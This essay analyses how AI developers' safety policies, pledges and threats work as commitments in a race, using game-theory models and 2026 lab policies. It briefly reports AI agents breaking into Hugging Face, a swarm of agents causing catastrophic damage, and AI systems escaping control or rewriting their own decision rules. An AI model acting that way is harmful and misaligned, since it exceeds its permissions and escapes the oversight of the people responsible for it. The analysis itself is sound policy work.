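AI developers know little about each other's internal decisions. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. As a partial remedy, it decided to publish its progress over time on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and says the figures are competitively sensitive.

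Dario Amodei says embedding evaluators in labs is the key step in making it possible to verify any promise to slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have let evaluators in but not given them the full access they were promised, partly to protect intellectual property. If he is right, rivals know less about what each lab is doing than the pledges suggest.

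A rival may also see a commitment but doubt that it will hold. In the same standoff, suppose B knows that A has bound itself but thinks A might still back down if challenged. If B puts the chance that A's commitment holds at *h*, pressing on is worth 100 − 200*h* to B and giving way is worth 40, so B gives way if *h* is above 30 percent. A commitment to race can therefore work even if the rival thinks it probably won't hold, because a collision would be so bad.

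Unlike a threat, a promise of restraint does not become more effective because a rival is afraid. A competitor that slows down because it trusts a promise may fall behind if the other side withdraws it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, shows how easily a company can change a promise. The 2024 version maintained a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The company abandoned this approach in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the change the policy's most significant update yet.

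Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The company must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so rivals may get no advance notice. Anthropic issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, though it described several of the changes as clarifications.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic for breaking its commitments. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake. Anthropic still raised $81 billion in November in the largest stock market launch on record, according to WPXI. We cannot tell how many employees or customers it lost, but the episode suggests that a company can survive breaking a prominent safety pledge.

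### When both sides commit first

A commitment can also fail because it is too binding. Schelling warned that a bargainer who makes his position immovable may demand more than the other side can concede, which leads to deadlock. If both sides bind themselves to incompatible positions, neither can yield when it learns what the other has done.

The standoff above shows how this can happen. Each developer now decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to bind itself to press on or to stay free. A developer that stays free gives way to one that is bound. If both stay free, we assume they agree to slow down together. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

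| | B stays free | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A stays free | 60, 60 | 40, 100 |
| A commits | 100, 40 | −100, −100 |

The decision to commit is a game of chicken. If *p* is the chance that B commits, A can expect 100 − 200*p* from committing and 60 − 20*p* from staying free. A therefore does better by committing if *p* is below two ninths, or about 22 percent. Suppose each developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other will commit. Each expects 80 from committing and 58 from staying free, so both commit, press on and get −100.

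A developer that could visibly commit a day earlier would get 100, so its rival would want to commit the day before that. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, examines this pressure to commit as soon as possible and warns that committing too soon can be disastrous. A party that commits very early may not yet know how determined its rival is, what the rival has already promised, or how dangerous the contest will be.

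Kokotajlo's argument concerns "consequentialists", meaning decision-makers that look only at the expected consequences of their choices and do not care whether a rival created the situation through bad behavior. If a rival has already bound itself, such a decision-maker gives way because doing so now has the better result. Its rivals can predict this, so they want to commit first.

Kokotajlo suggests that people who build AGI and let it modify itself may be creating a commitment race. His post describes its claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", though a later note says they have stood the test of time. Companies and governments usually commit slowly, since data centers take years to build and laws have to pass, so rivals often have time to notice and object. An AI system that could rewrite its own decision rules might commit much faster.

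A conditional commitment can reduce the danger. Developer A could bind itself to slow down if B also binds itself to slow down, and to press on otherwise. If B adopts the same rule, both slow down and get 60. But the rule still leads to a collision if B has already bound itself to press on. The two sides must also agree on what counts as slowing down, or each may conclude that the other has broken the condition.

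### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

AI developers have put conditions about their rivals into their safety policies. To tell whether such a condition is an escalation threat, it helps to ask whether it demands something of a rival, whether the threatened action would raise the shared risk, whether the developer would carry it out, and whether the rival's compliance would stop it.

OpenAI published a clause of this kind in its April 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for its most dangerous models. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards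 at a more protective level, which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

The clause was apparently still in force on September 1, 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 announcement as the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A rewritten version may have replaced the clause since September 1.

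OpenAI does not tell its rivals to do anything, though they can infer that it would prefer them to use comparable safeguards. If a rival released a dangerous system, OpenAI would probably have its own reasons to relax its requirements, since safeguards can be expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. The clause is therefore closer to what Schelling calls a warning than to a threat.

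The adjustment's effect on the shared risk depends on the type of danger. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from the rival's model, a slightly less protected OpenAI model may add little risk. Loss of control is different because each company's system could escape separately. Suppose the rival's system has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and relaxed safeguards raise the chance for OpenAI's system from 1 to 2 percent. If the two risks are independent, the combined risk rises from about 6 to about 7 percent. OpenAI might call that increase too small to be meaningful, and outsiders could not easily prove otherwise.

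A rival can avoid triggering the clause by not releasing the unsafe system, but OpenAI does not promise to restore its requirements if the rival releases it and adds safeguards later. That omission would be a serious defect in a threat, because the rival would gain nothing by complying late.

The clause mainly excuses OpenAI from restraint that would be unusually burdensome. Fortune (2025) reported that it drew criticism when it appeared. The online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The requirements to confirm the danger and admit the change do limit the excuse, since OpenAI could not secretly lower its safeguards without violating its own policy.

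### Anthropic's promises about its competitors

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic gives a similar reason for no longer promising to stop alone. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, it writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Similarly, in Polborn's model, the most reckless player determines the danger for everyone.

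Version 3.0 already had an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors, and later versions keep it. They apply mainly to "highly capable" models. Anthropic would count a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research appeared to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In version 3.4, the commitments cover three situations:

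- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own work until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at this level has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.
- If a competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will try to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

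These commitments to delay are promises rather than threats, because delaying would lower the shared risk. Anthropic's policy says they may help to avoid an "inadvertent" race to the bottom, in which developers cut safety only because they expect others to. A competitor can get Anthropic to be somewhat more careful by proving that its own safety work is strong.

However, every competitor at this level has to meet the standard, so one careless or secretive developer is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. If there are four competitors and Anthropic has an independent 90 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each, it gets strong evidence about all four only 66 percent of the time. The commitment that applies when Anthropic has a lead also ends if a laggard catches up, so the laggard's progress can end the leader's caution without any threat.

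Anthropic's commitments to pause do not cover a close race against a careless rival, where it would give up the most by pausing. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the commitments do not cover, but it does not promise to. This tells the rival that Anthropic may keep going, and it gives Anthropic an excuse in advance for doing so. It is not a threat, because Anthropic does not say it would act more dangerously to make the rival yield.

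### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does, which is nearly the opposite of an escalation threat. The Charter leaves the details to separate agreements but says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

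OpenAI's promise to help a careful project that is close to success would reward a rival for being careful. A rival that believed the promise would have less need to hurry, and it would find it harder to believe a threat from OpenAI to race against it to the end.

It is uncertain whether OpenAI would keep this promise. The company itself decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to AGI, and helping the rival would mean giving up a great deal of money. In November 2026 OpenAI said it wanted many companies to succeed rather than a single winner. That statement about continuing competition is compatible with the Charter, whose promise applies when one company is about to reach AGI.

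### The exchange on slowing down in 2026

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that the industry improve its models more slowly. He worried that AI had begun to help build its successors faster, and that a more capable swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. His plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination within democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, without waiting for its rivals, and asked governments to require other companies to do the same.

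Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he agreed in substance on "the need to pace the frontier" and pledged to give independent evaluators similar access. Elon Musk answered, "Dario is right." Outlook India observes that neither reply fully endorsed the plan. The pledges on evaluators could reassure rivals, but they do not commit either company to slowing down if the other does.

Competition law may help explain why AI companies announce their own policies rather than offer rivals a bargain, since a company that fears a lawsuit will find it safer to act alone. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), from a Greek technology news site, reports that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Lawyers warned that coordination among the labs might count as restricting output, which American law can forbid.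 Amodei asked the government to consider an exemption, while OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, thought the labs did not need one.

When a leader asks everyone to slow down, rivals may also suspect that it is trying to protect its lead. Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere, suggested that the leading labs could use stricter safety standards for this purpose.

According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from the same month, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The accord sets no limit on speed, so a company can accelerate without breaking it, and it requires nothing of companies or countries that did not sign.

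President Donald Trump rejected calls to slow down, arguing that China could then get ahead. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In these statements, Trump neither asks China to do anything nor offers to slow down if China does. Chinese officials could still take them as a sign that the United States is committed to racing, which might encourage China to race or, under MAIM, to prepare for sabotage.

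China's public response was also hostile. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to President Xi Jinping, but a brief paraphrase in a newsletter is weak evidence that Xi said it. Amodei had given China some reason for suspicion. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China. The Chinese government may therefore doubt that it could slow down safely.

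Amodei's second essay welcomes American moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not bind either government to stop.

The main change since October is that Anthropic has delayed its next model. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company would postpone the first stage of training from November to January, or longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress. He considers six weeks "substantial," WPXI reports, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

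A race can stay fast despite a single delay. Researchers from the nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that doubled its pace but lost six weeks of the year would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as the year before. Anthropic wants other companies to slow down too, but the delay does not depend on whether they do.

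Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise depends on Anthropic's own beliefs, and Mowshowitz asks why Amodei is confident the company would notice if it were wrong. OpenAI made a similar statement that month, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. It called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make".

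OpenAI's statement compares two outcomes but leaves out a third, in which a careless rival builds superintelligence first. A company that fears this outcome may still race because it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, which is the reasoning behind the saviour premium. In an earlier post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wrote that "we should not pursue" fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. That is also weaker than a promise not to pursue it even if a rival does.

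The table applies the four questions to the main texts.

| Text | Demand on a rival | Would the act raise shared risk? | Would it happen? | What would compliance change? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause on rivals | Implied | Possibly | Probably | OpenAI would have no excuse to relax its safeguards | Excuse, close to a warning |
| Anthropic's competitor commitments | Implied | No | Uncertain | Anthropic would delay if its safety work fell short | Promise, with an excuse if the conditions fail |
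| OpenAI's Charter | Implied | No | Uncertain | OpenAI would help the rival | Promise |
| Pledges on evaluators | None as a condition | No | Partly, so far | Nothing | Unconditional pledge |
| White House accord | None | No | Uncertain | Nothing | Joint pledge |
| Trump's refusal to slow down | None | Yes, if racing adds danger | Yes | Nothing | Excuse |

### Why a safety policy can act like a threat

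None of these texts contains an open threat to raise the shared risk unless a rival yields. The texts are all public, so such threats may still have been made privately. A developer would have good reason not to make one in public, since it would be telling its own customers, employees and regulators that it was willing to endanger them.

A conditional safety policy can affect a rival as a threat would, whatever the developer intended. Suppose a developer would gain 10 by relaxing its safeguards after a rival releases an unsafe system. If it had promised never to relax them, it might lose 15 by breaking that promise, so it would keep them. If its policy allows an exception for this case, it might lose only 3 by publicly admitting the change, so it would relax them and come out 7 ahead. The exception therefore gives the rival more reason to expect a response.

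The rival can take that response into account before it releases anything. Suppose an early release is worth 2 to the rival, but would lead the developer to add 1 percentage point to the chance of disaster. If the rival counts a disaster as a loss of 1,000, the added risk is an expected loss of 10, so it keeps its safeguards. If it counts a disaster as a loss of only 100, the expected loss is 1, so it releases early. Like an explicit threat, the policy works best on rivals that already fear disaster.

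These policies could also trigger one another. Several developers might each promise to stay somewhat safer than their least careful competitor, but allow themselves to relax when that competitor does. One unsafe release could then lead all of them to lower their safeguards, even if none had wanted to frighten anyone. Even if the release was a mistake and its developer corrected it within weeks, the added danger could remain unless the policies also required the others to restore their safeguards.

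## How escalation threats change the chance of disaster

An escalation threat makes disaster less likely if the rival yields, and more likely if the rival refuses and the threatener goes ahead. Whether it lowers the risk on balance depends on how often it works. Suppose a race carries a risk *p*₀ without a threat, *p*_L if a threat succeeds and *p*_H if it fails. If the threat succeeds with probability *s*, the total risk is *sp*_L + (1 − *s*)*p*_H, which is below *p*₀ only if

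*s* > (*p*_H − *p*₀) / (*p*_H − *p*_L).

This break-even calculation is our own, not a published result, and the numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Situation | No threat (*p*₀) | Threat succeeds (*p*_L) | Threat fails (*p*_H) | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 4% | 16% | 50% |
| Failure is more dangerous | 10% | 4% | 30% | 77% |
| The threatener keeps only part of its assurance | 10% | 8% | 16% | 75% |
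| The threatener usually backs down if the rival refuses | 10% | 4% | 12% | 25% |

A bluffer who always backs down adds no danger, but a rival that expects this has no reason to yield. Commitment devices make a threat more believable but also more dangerous if it fails.

In Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, military threats succeeded 20 percent of the time when the challenger had nuclear weapons and 32 percent of the time when it did not. Even at 32 percent, the threat in the starting case would raise the risk of disaster from 10 to about 12 percent. Threats in an AI race could succeed more often, but they would have to succeed much more often to lower the risk.

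A competitor may still gain from a threat that raises the total risk of disaster. Suppose a laggard values winning at 100, losing at 40 and a disaster at −100, and would lose without a threat. In the starting case, a threat with a 40 percent chance of success raises the laggard's expected payoff from 26 to about 47, while the risk of disaster rises from 10 to 11.2 percent. A competitor's decision to make a threat is therefore not evidence that the threat reduces the danger.

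### A threat that holds a bargain together

The most favorable case for escalation threats is a threat to resume racing if the other side breaks an agreement. If the two sides would have raced anyway, a failed threat only returns them to the risk they started with, so *p*_H equals *p*₀ and any chance of success lowers the total risk.

*The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from 2022 by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, models a bargain of this kind between two states. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they are not building weapons. Each state in the model has a stock of AI knowledge, and the leader has more than the laggard. Three things happen in each period:

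1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery, and may also cause a failure that harms both states.
3. The leader decides how much of its knowledge to share.

Some discovery will eventually produce "transformative AI" and end the race, but nobody knows in advance which one. In every later period, the winner benefits and the loser suffers. Ordinary discoveries are also valuable, especially to a state that has them to itself. If the leader shares a discovery it has already tested, the laggard can use it without risking a failure.

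Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the bargain ends for good and both go back to competing, a punishment game theorists call a *grim trigger*. While the bargain holds, the leader is sure of reaching transformative AI first, the laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and only one state is causing failures.

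The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out, but then the gap would widen with every discovery. Once the laggard was too far behind to compete, the leader could stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and resume racing while it still had a chance, so the leader would stop paying even sooner, and the deal could collapse at the start. Stafford and Trager find that payments work in some cases, including some in which sharing technology fails. Payments tend to fail when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. Sharing technology avoids this problem because the laggard stays close enough to threaten to race.

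### Why the gap can be too small or too large

In one of the draft's examples, a period of research has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being transformative AI. The bargain works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind.

| Gap | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Willing to share | Prefers to race | Race |
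| 2 discoveries | Willing to share | Willing to stop | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Prefers to keep its discoveries | Willing to stop | Race |

A laggard that is only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. When the gap is three or more discoveries, the leader is so likely to win that it does not need the bargain. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect".

In this example, the laggard's threat is credible however far behind it is. A period of research lowers the laggard's payoff by 1.25 on average, including the harm from its own failures, but the knowledge it expects to gain is worth about 3.4 in the long run. When the laggard is far behind, though, its threat is too weak to change the leader's behavior, because the leader gains 0.45 per period by keeping one more discovery to itself and would lose only 0.25 per period from the laggard's failures.

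Higher stakes can make the bargain easier. In the example, losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 in every later period. If the loss were only 1, the leader would have less to fear from a race and would not share, whatever the gap. When the profits from ordinary AI are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up on its own, so a large gap is enough to prevent a race. When those profits are very large, no gap allows a bargain.

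### When one side cannot check on the other

The basic model assumes that both states see everything, so Stafford and Trager also test two versions in which one state cannot check whether the other is cheating.

In one version, the laggard can do research in secret. It cannot make much use of its discoveries without revealing the research, and if an experiment causes a failure, the leader realizes what happened and ends the deal. Sometimes the laggard still benefits from secret research, and then the leader never agrees to share. But if transformative AI is probably far off, or failures are likely or very harmful, the laggard does better by keeping the deal.

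In the other version, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader has to hand one over on a fixed schedule. An unlucky leader may have nothing new to give, and the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating, so the deal can collapse even when both sides are honest. The deal can still be worthwhile if discoveries are moderately frequent and valuable, and each is unlikely to be the decisive one.

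These results show that a bargain does not need perfect monitoring, but in each version only one side lacks information. Stafford and Trager add that large-scale cheating would require hiring people and acquiring resources, which outsiders would probably notice. That is more reassuring about huge data centers than about better algorithms, which a small team might develop in secret.

### The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty

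The draft's real-world case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should forbid transferring nuclear weapons technology to countries that lacked it. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between states with and without nuclear weapons. In 1958, American intelligence had judged that some of the objectors could build nuclear weapons within a decade. The superpowers began revising the text in the second half of 1967, and the version the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 promised help with peaceful nuclear technology.

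About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager think the Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, and that the superpowers made concessions because several countries were close to building a bomb. But the historian Dane Swango argues that the United States did not see the treaty as a commitment to provide assistance, and was willing to help some countries that stayed outside it. Some studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons, although one of them finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons program less likely. Alliances with nuclear-armed states gave many countries another reason to hold back. The case suggests that countries that are behind in a race but able to compete can get something in return for restraint, but it does not show how much of the restraint came from the bargain.

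### What the model implies for a slowdown in AI

If governments agreed to slow AI development and verify each other's compliance, each would need to keep enough chips and researchers to credibly threaten to resume the race. A government that dismantled its project would lose that threat, like the laggard that accepts payments and falls behind. But these reserves would also help a government cheat, so inspectors would have to watch them closely.

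A grim trigger, which permanently restarts the race after a single reported violation, would be dangerous if inspectors made mistakes. With a 2 percent chance of a false alarm each month, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 21 percent. A short, limited response would be safer but would deter cheating less.

Unlike in a real slowdown, the leader in the model never slows down and eventually builds transformative AI alone. If each state's research had a 5 percent chance of causing a failure in each period, the bargain would cut the chance of at least one failure per period from just under 10 percent to 5 percent. A real slowdown would require the leader to give up speed as well, so the leader would need a stronger reason to agree.

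The model also assumes that every new discovery is equally likely to end the race, so the laggard cannot tell when the end is near. In reality, a government might learn that its rival was a few months from transformative AI. It would then have little reason to keep its side of the bargain, because the leader does not share the final discovery.

Finally, the model assumes that both states survive every failure and can punish cheating afterward. If a resumed race could destroy both, a government might hesitate to carry out its threat. A failed bargain could also be worse than no bargain, because it would leave the laggard with more advanced technology. If this raised *p*_H from 10 to 12 percent, the threat would need to succeed at least 25 percent of the time to lower the total risk. A threat to cut safety work would still have to succeed much more often.

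### Danger from the threat itself

A laggard that skips tests to frighten the leader puts everyone at risk before the leader responds. In the starting case, if skipping tests adds 2 percentage points to the risk whether or not the threat works, the threat must succeed at least 67 percent of the time, rather than 50 percent, to avoid making disaster more likely. If it adds more than 6 points, even a threat that is certain to succeed makes disaster more likely.

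Both models and cases support the concern that escalation threats raise the chance of disaster. In Powell's model of brinkmanship, a threat works only if it creates real danger. The near misses in the Cuban missile crisis and during Nixon's bomber flights show that the danger was real, but because none of them led to war, they don't show how large it was.

Threatening a rival with a penalty that harms only the rival can reduce this danger. Tan, for example, proposes a deposit that a developer would lose by deploying AGI without a safety certificate. An escrow account or a catastrophe bond would keep the money beyond the developer's reach. The penalty has to come before any disaster, because there might be nobody left to collect it afterward.

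Tan's formula sets the deposit at twice the harm to each competitor, or 200 if that harm is 100. The formula assumes the developer loses the deposit only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe, but under the rule, a developer that deploys without a certificate always loses it. If the AGI has a 90 percent chance of being safe, a certain loss of 20 has the same effect as losing 200 only if the AGI is unsafe.

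Even that amount is a fifth of the cost of a global catastrophe, and no company could pay it. Tan therefore expects liability to work best for serious but survivable disasters, and argues that a smaller deposit would still help. A developer that expected to dominate its rivals might be willing to lose the deposit. The proposal also needs a regulator with authority over every competitor, and rival states have no such regulator.

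### The advantage of seeming careless

In brinkmanship, the side less worried about disaster has the advantage. Powell applies his model to a dispute between the United States and a small nuclear-armed state, in which the United States decides whether to intervene and the small state decides whether to resist. The tougher the small state appears, the less likely the United States is to intervene, and the more likely the small state is to resist an intervention. The small state's expected payoff rises while that of the United States falls.

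An AI developer that seemed careless could gain in the same way. Stafford and Trager note that groups that mainly want a safer race may be unable to make a convincing threat to race unsafely. The competitors that take safety least seriously would then gain the most influence from threats.

The evidence that carelessness gives an advantage comes mainly from models. Payne's simulated crises offer some support, since opponents took advantage of GPT-5.2's restraint. But Nixon's attempt to look like a madman failed, and a developer that seemed reckless would also worry its customers and regulators.

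A safety-minded foundation or government could instead threaten to give money and computing power to a more careful rival if any company cut its safety tests. Suppose cutting tests would raise a company's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, but the help to its rival would lower it by 15. The company would then do better to keep its tests. Carrying out the threat might even make the race safer, and if companies believed it, the funder would not have to spend anything. Stafford and Trager suggest this idea but leave it for future research.

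Sharing the prize would also make carelessness less useful. Tan discusses a *windfall clause*, under which the winner of the race would give part of the gains to others. The table compares the deposit in Tan's formula with the share of the prize that the second competitor would need to receive. Either one would make a developer as cautious as someone who counted both competitors' losses. The calculations use an investment cost of 1 and a 90 percent chance that the AGI is safe.

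| Harm from a disaster to each competitor | Deposit needed | Share of the prize needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 100 | 200 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 49.8% |

The deposit grows without limit, but the share never exceeds one half, so the winner could always pay it. Sharing would also lower the competitors' resolve. Suppose winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. A developer that values a disaster at −900 would accept a risk of up to 10 percent to win, while one that values it at −100 would accept up to 50 percent. If the winner kept 52 and the loser got 48, these limits would fall to about 0.4 and 2.6 percent. The less fearful developer would still have more resolve, but neither would have much reason to take risks.

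The main weakness is that the winner might not pay. A court might be able to make a company pay, but a state that could dominate all the others might ignore its promise. Money would also be poor compensation for a state that feared conquest. The required share never exceeds one half, but setting it correctly requires an estimate of how likely and how harmful a disaster would be. Tan would rather set the share too high than too low, because the main harm from an unnecessary delay is that the benefits of AGI arrive later.

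### When safety work weakens a threat

A competitor that relies on a dangerous threat has a reason not to reduce the danger. Suppose a leader would get 100 by pressing on safely and 40 by slowing down, and values a disaster at −900. It will slow down if pressing on would add more than 6 percentage points of risk. A laggard's untested model would add 10 points, so the threat works if the leader believes the laggard will carry it out if refused and hold back if the leader slows down. If the laggard then found a way to contain its model that cut the added risk to 4 points, the leader would press on, and the laggard would have lost its bargaining power by making its model safer.

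A laggard in this position might delay the safety work or hide its results. In some cases, the safety improvement could raise the total risk, because the leader would have slowed down without it.

This concern is only theoretical. Most developers have good reasons to make their models safer, such as keeping customers and avoiding accidents, and these would often outweigh a small loss of bargaining power. The leader has an incentive to give the laggard better safety tools, since this would weaken the laggard's threat. The tools would reduce the danger if the laggard later cut its tests, but they would also give the leader less reason to slow down.

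### When partial protection makes its owner press harder

Protection against a disaster can make a competitor more willing to risk one. Powell examines whether the missile defense system that President George W. Bush ordered in December 2002 could have this effect. Supporters of the system argued that without it, a small state with a few nuclear missiles could deter the United States from defending its interests.

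Missile defense does not stop an enemy from launching an attack, but it reduces the expected harm. If the system stops a fraction *e* of the harm, and *W*, *Q* and *X* are again the values of prevailing, yielding and disaster, its owner behaves as if its resolve were

*R*(*e*) = (*W* − *Q*) / (*W* − (1 − *e*)*X*).

For a country with *W* = 100, *Q* = 40 and *X* = −900, resolve is 6 percent without defenses, 11 percent when *e* is 0.5, and 32 percent when *e* is 0.9.

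Without defenses, the United States would usually stay out of a dispute with a very determined opponent, so the risk of nuclear war would be low. Better defenses make the United States more willing to intervene. It then becomes less clear which side is more resolute, and this makes a crisis more dangerous. In Powell's examples with a determined opponent, the chance of a nuclear attack falls below its original level only if the defenses are almost perfect. The chance that a weapon reaches the United States also rises at first and falls only once the defenses are very good.

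Suppose new defenses stop 80 percent of attacks, but their owner enters disputes it would previously have avoided, so the chance of an attack rises from 0.1 to 1 percent. The chance that a weapon gets through then doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

This can happen even if the United States does not overestimate its defenses. It presses harder because doing so improves its expected result, even after accounting for the greater danger. Powell cites a reported design goal of 95 percent effectiveness. Former defense secretary William Perry expected 80 to 90 percent in tests within a few years, and much less in real use. The model's other values are only suggestive, so the model cannot show exactly how effective a real system would have to be.

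Partial progress on AI safety could have a similar effect. The closest parallel is a country that protects its own population, for example by stockpiling vaccines and securing its power grid against AI-assisted attacks. That country would have less to lose from a dangerous race than its rival, so it could press harder. The rival would face more danger without any more protection.

A method that makes AI systems easier to control also protects a developer's rival. It could still make the developer bolder in a standoff, which would add to the risk compensation that occurs without any threats. Powell's model protects only one side, so it does not show what would happen if both developers had the method. Sharing the method would at least avoid leaving one side exposed while the other became bolder.

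Developers could also agree beforehand on how fast to proceed after a safety improvement, so that they did not use all of it to take new risks. That agreement would be hard to enforce without a reliable measure of safety. The argument for expecting this harm in AI is based on a model of a different danger, and it has not been tested in any AI race.

### Secrecy and haste under the threat of sabotage

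A government that fears sabotage has reasons both to hide its AI project and to finish it quickly. Suppose its rivals have a 5 percent chance of stopping the project in any month. A project that takes two years then has a 29 percent chance of finishing, while one that takes a year has a 54 percent chance. If skipping safety work would cut the time from two years to one, the threat of sabotage gives the government a strong reason to skip it.

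Under MAIM, sabotage would come before a project did any harm, so a government would have reason to hide its project from the beginning. Hiding the project protects it from attack but also prevents outsiders from noticing unsafe practices. It also makes mistakes more likely. *Against racing to AGI* warns that a rival might fire missiles at a data center because it wrongly believed a dangerous project was inside. The MIRI essay points out that proposals to stop dangerous projects by force assume that outsiders can monitor progress and intervene in time, and secrecy would make both harder.

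The case for this harm rests mainly on argument. Of the stabilizing measures that Hendrycks and Khoja favor, inspections are the most relevant to secrecy, but they would help only if opening a project to inspectors made a government less likely to be attacked. Otherwise, the government would be showing its rivals what to target.

Deterrence could also slow AI development, leaving more time for safety research. This depends largely on whether governments respond to the threat by stopping their projects or by hiding them. Projects that need enormous data centers are hard to hide, so their owners may be more likely to stop, but this could change if developers learned to train powerful models with less hardware.

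Inspections can also alarm a laggard near the end of a race, so Tan recommends combining them with a shared prize, which would leave the laggard with less to lose by waiting. This may not be enough if the laggard fears conquest more than lost income.

### When people treat warnings as bargaining

Competitors that use danger to pressure each other may make honest warnings harder to believe. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new AI system is highly dangerous. It expects the developer to warn it 90 percent of the time if the system is dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it is not. After a warning, the government should raise its estimate to about 69 percent.

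Now suppose the government thinks the developer often exaggerates danger to slow its rivals, and would issue a warning 70 percent of the time even if the system were safe. The same warning should then raise the government's estimate that the system is dangerous only to 24 percent. The government would discount an honest developer's warning just as much if it could not tell that developer apart from a manipulative one.

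This argument is about how people should respond to unreliable warnings, and it isn't evidence of how they actually respond. The Global Times and Aidan Gomez voiced this kind of suspicion about the leading labs' safety proposals in 2026, but neither was responding to an escalation threat, and both had their own reasons to object.

Developers can make warnings more believable by publishing evidence that others can check, or by letting independent evaluators test the system and report the results. A developer can also act on its warning, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model. A delay is stronger evidence than a statement because the developer loses time. But a developer that had already planned to wait for other reasons could present the delay as a sacrifice, so outsiders would still need a way to check its plans.
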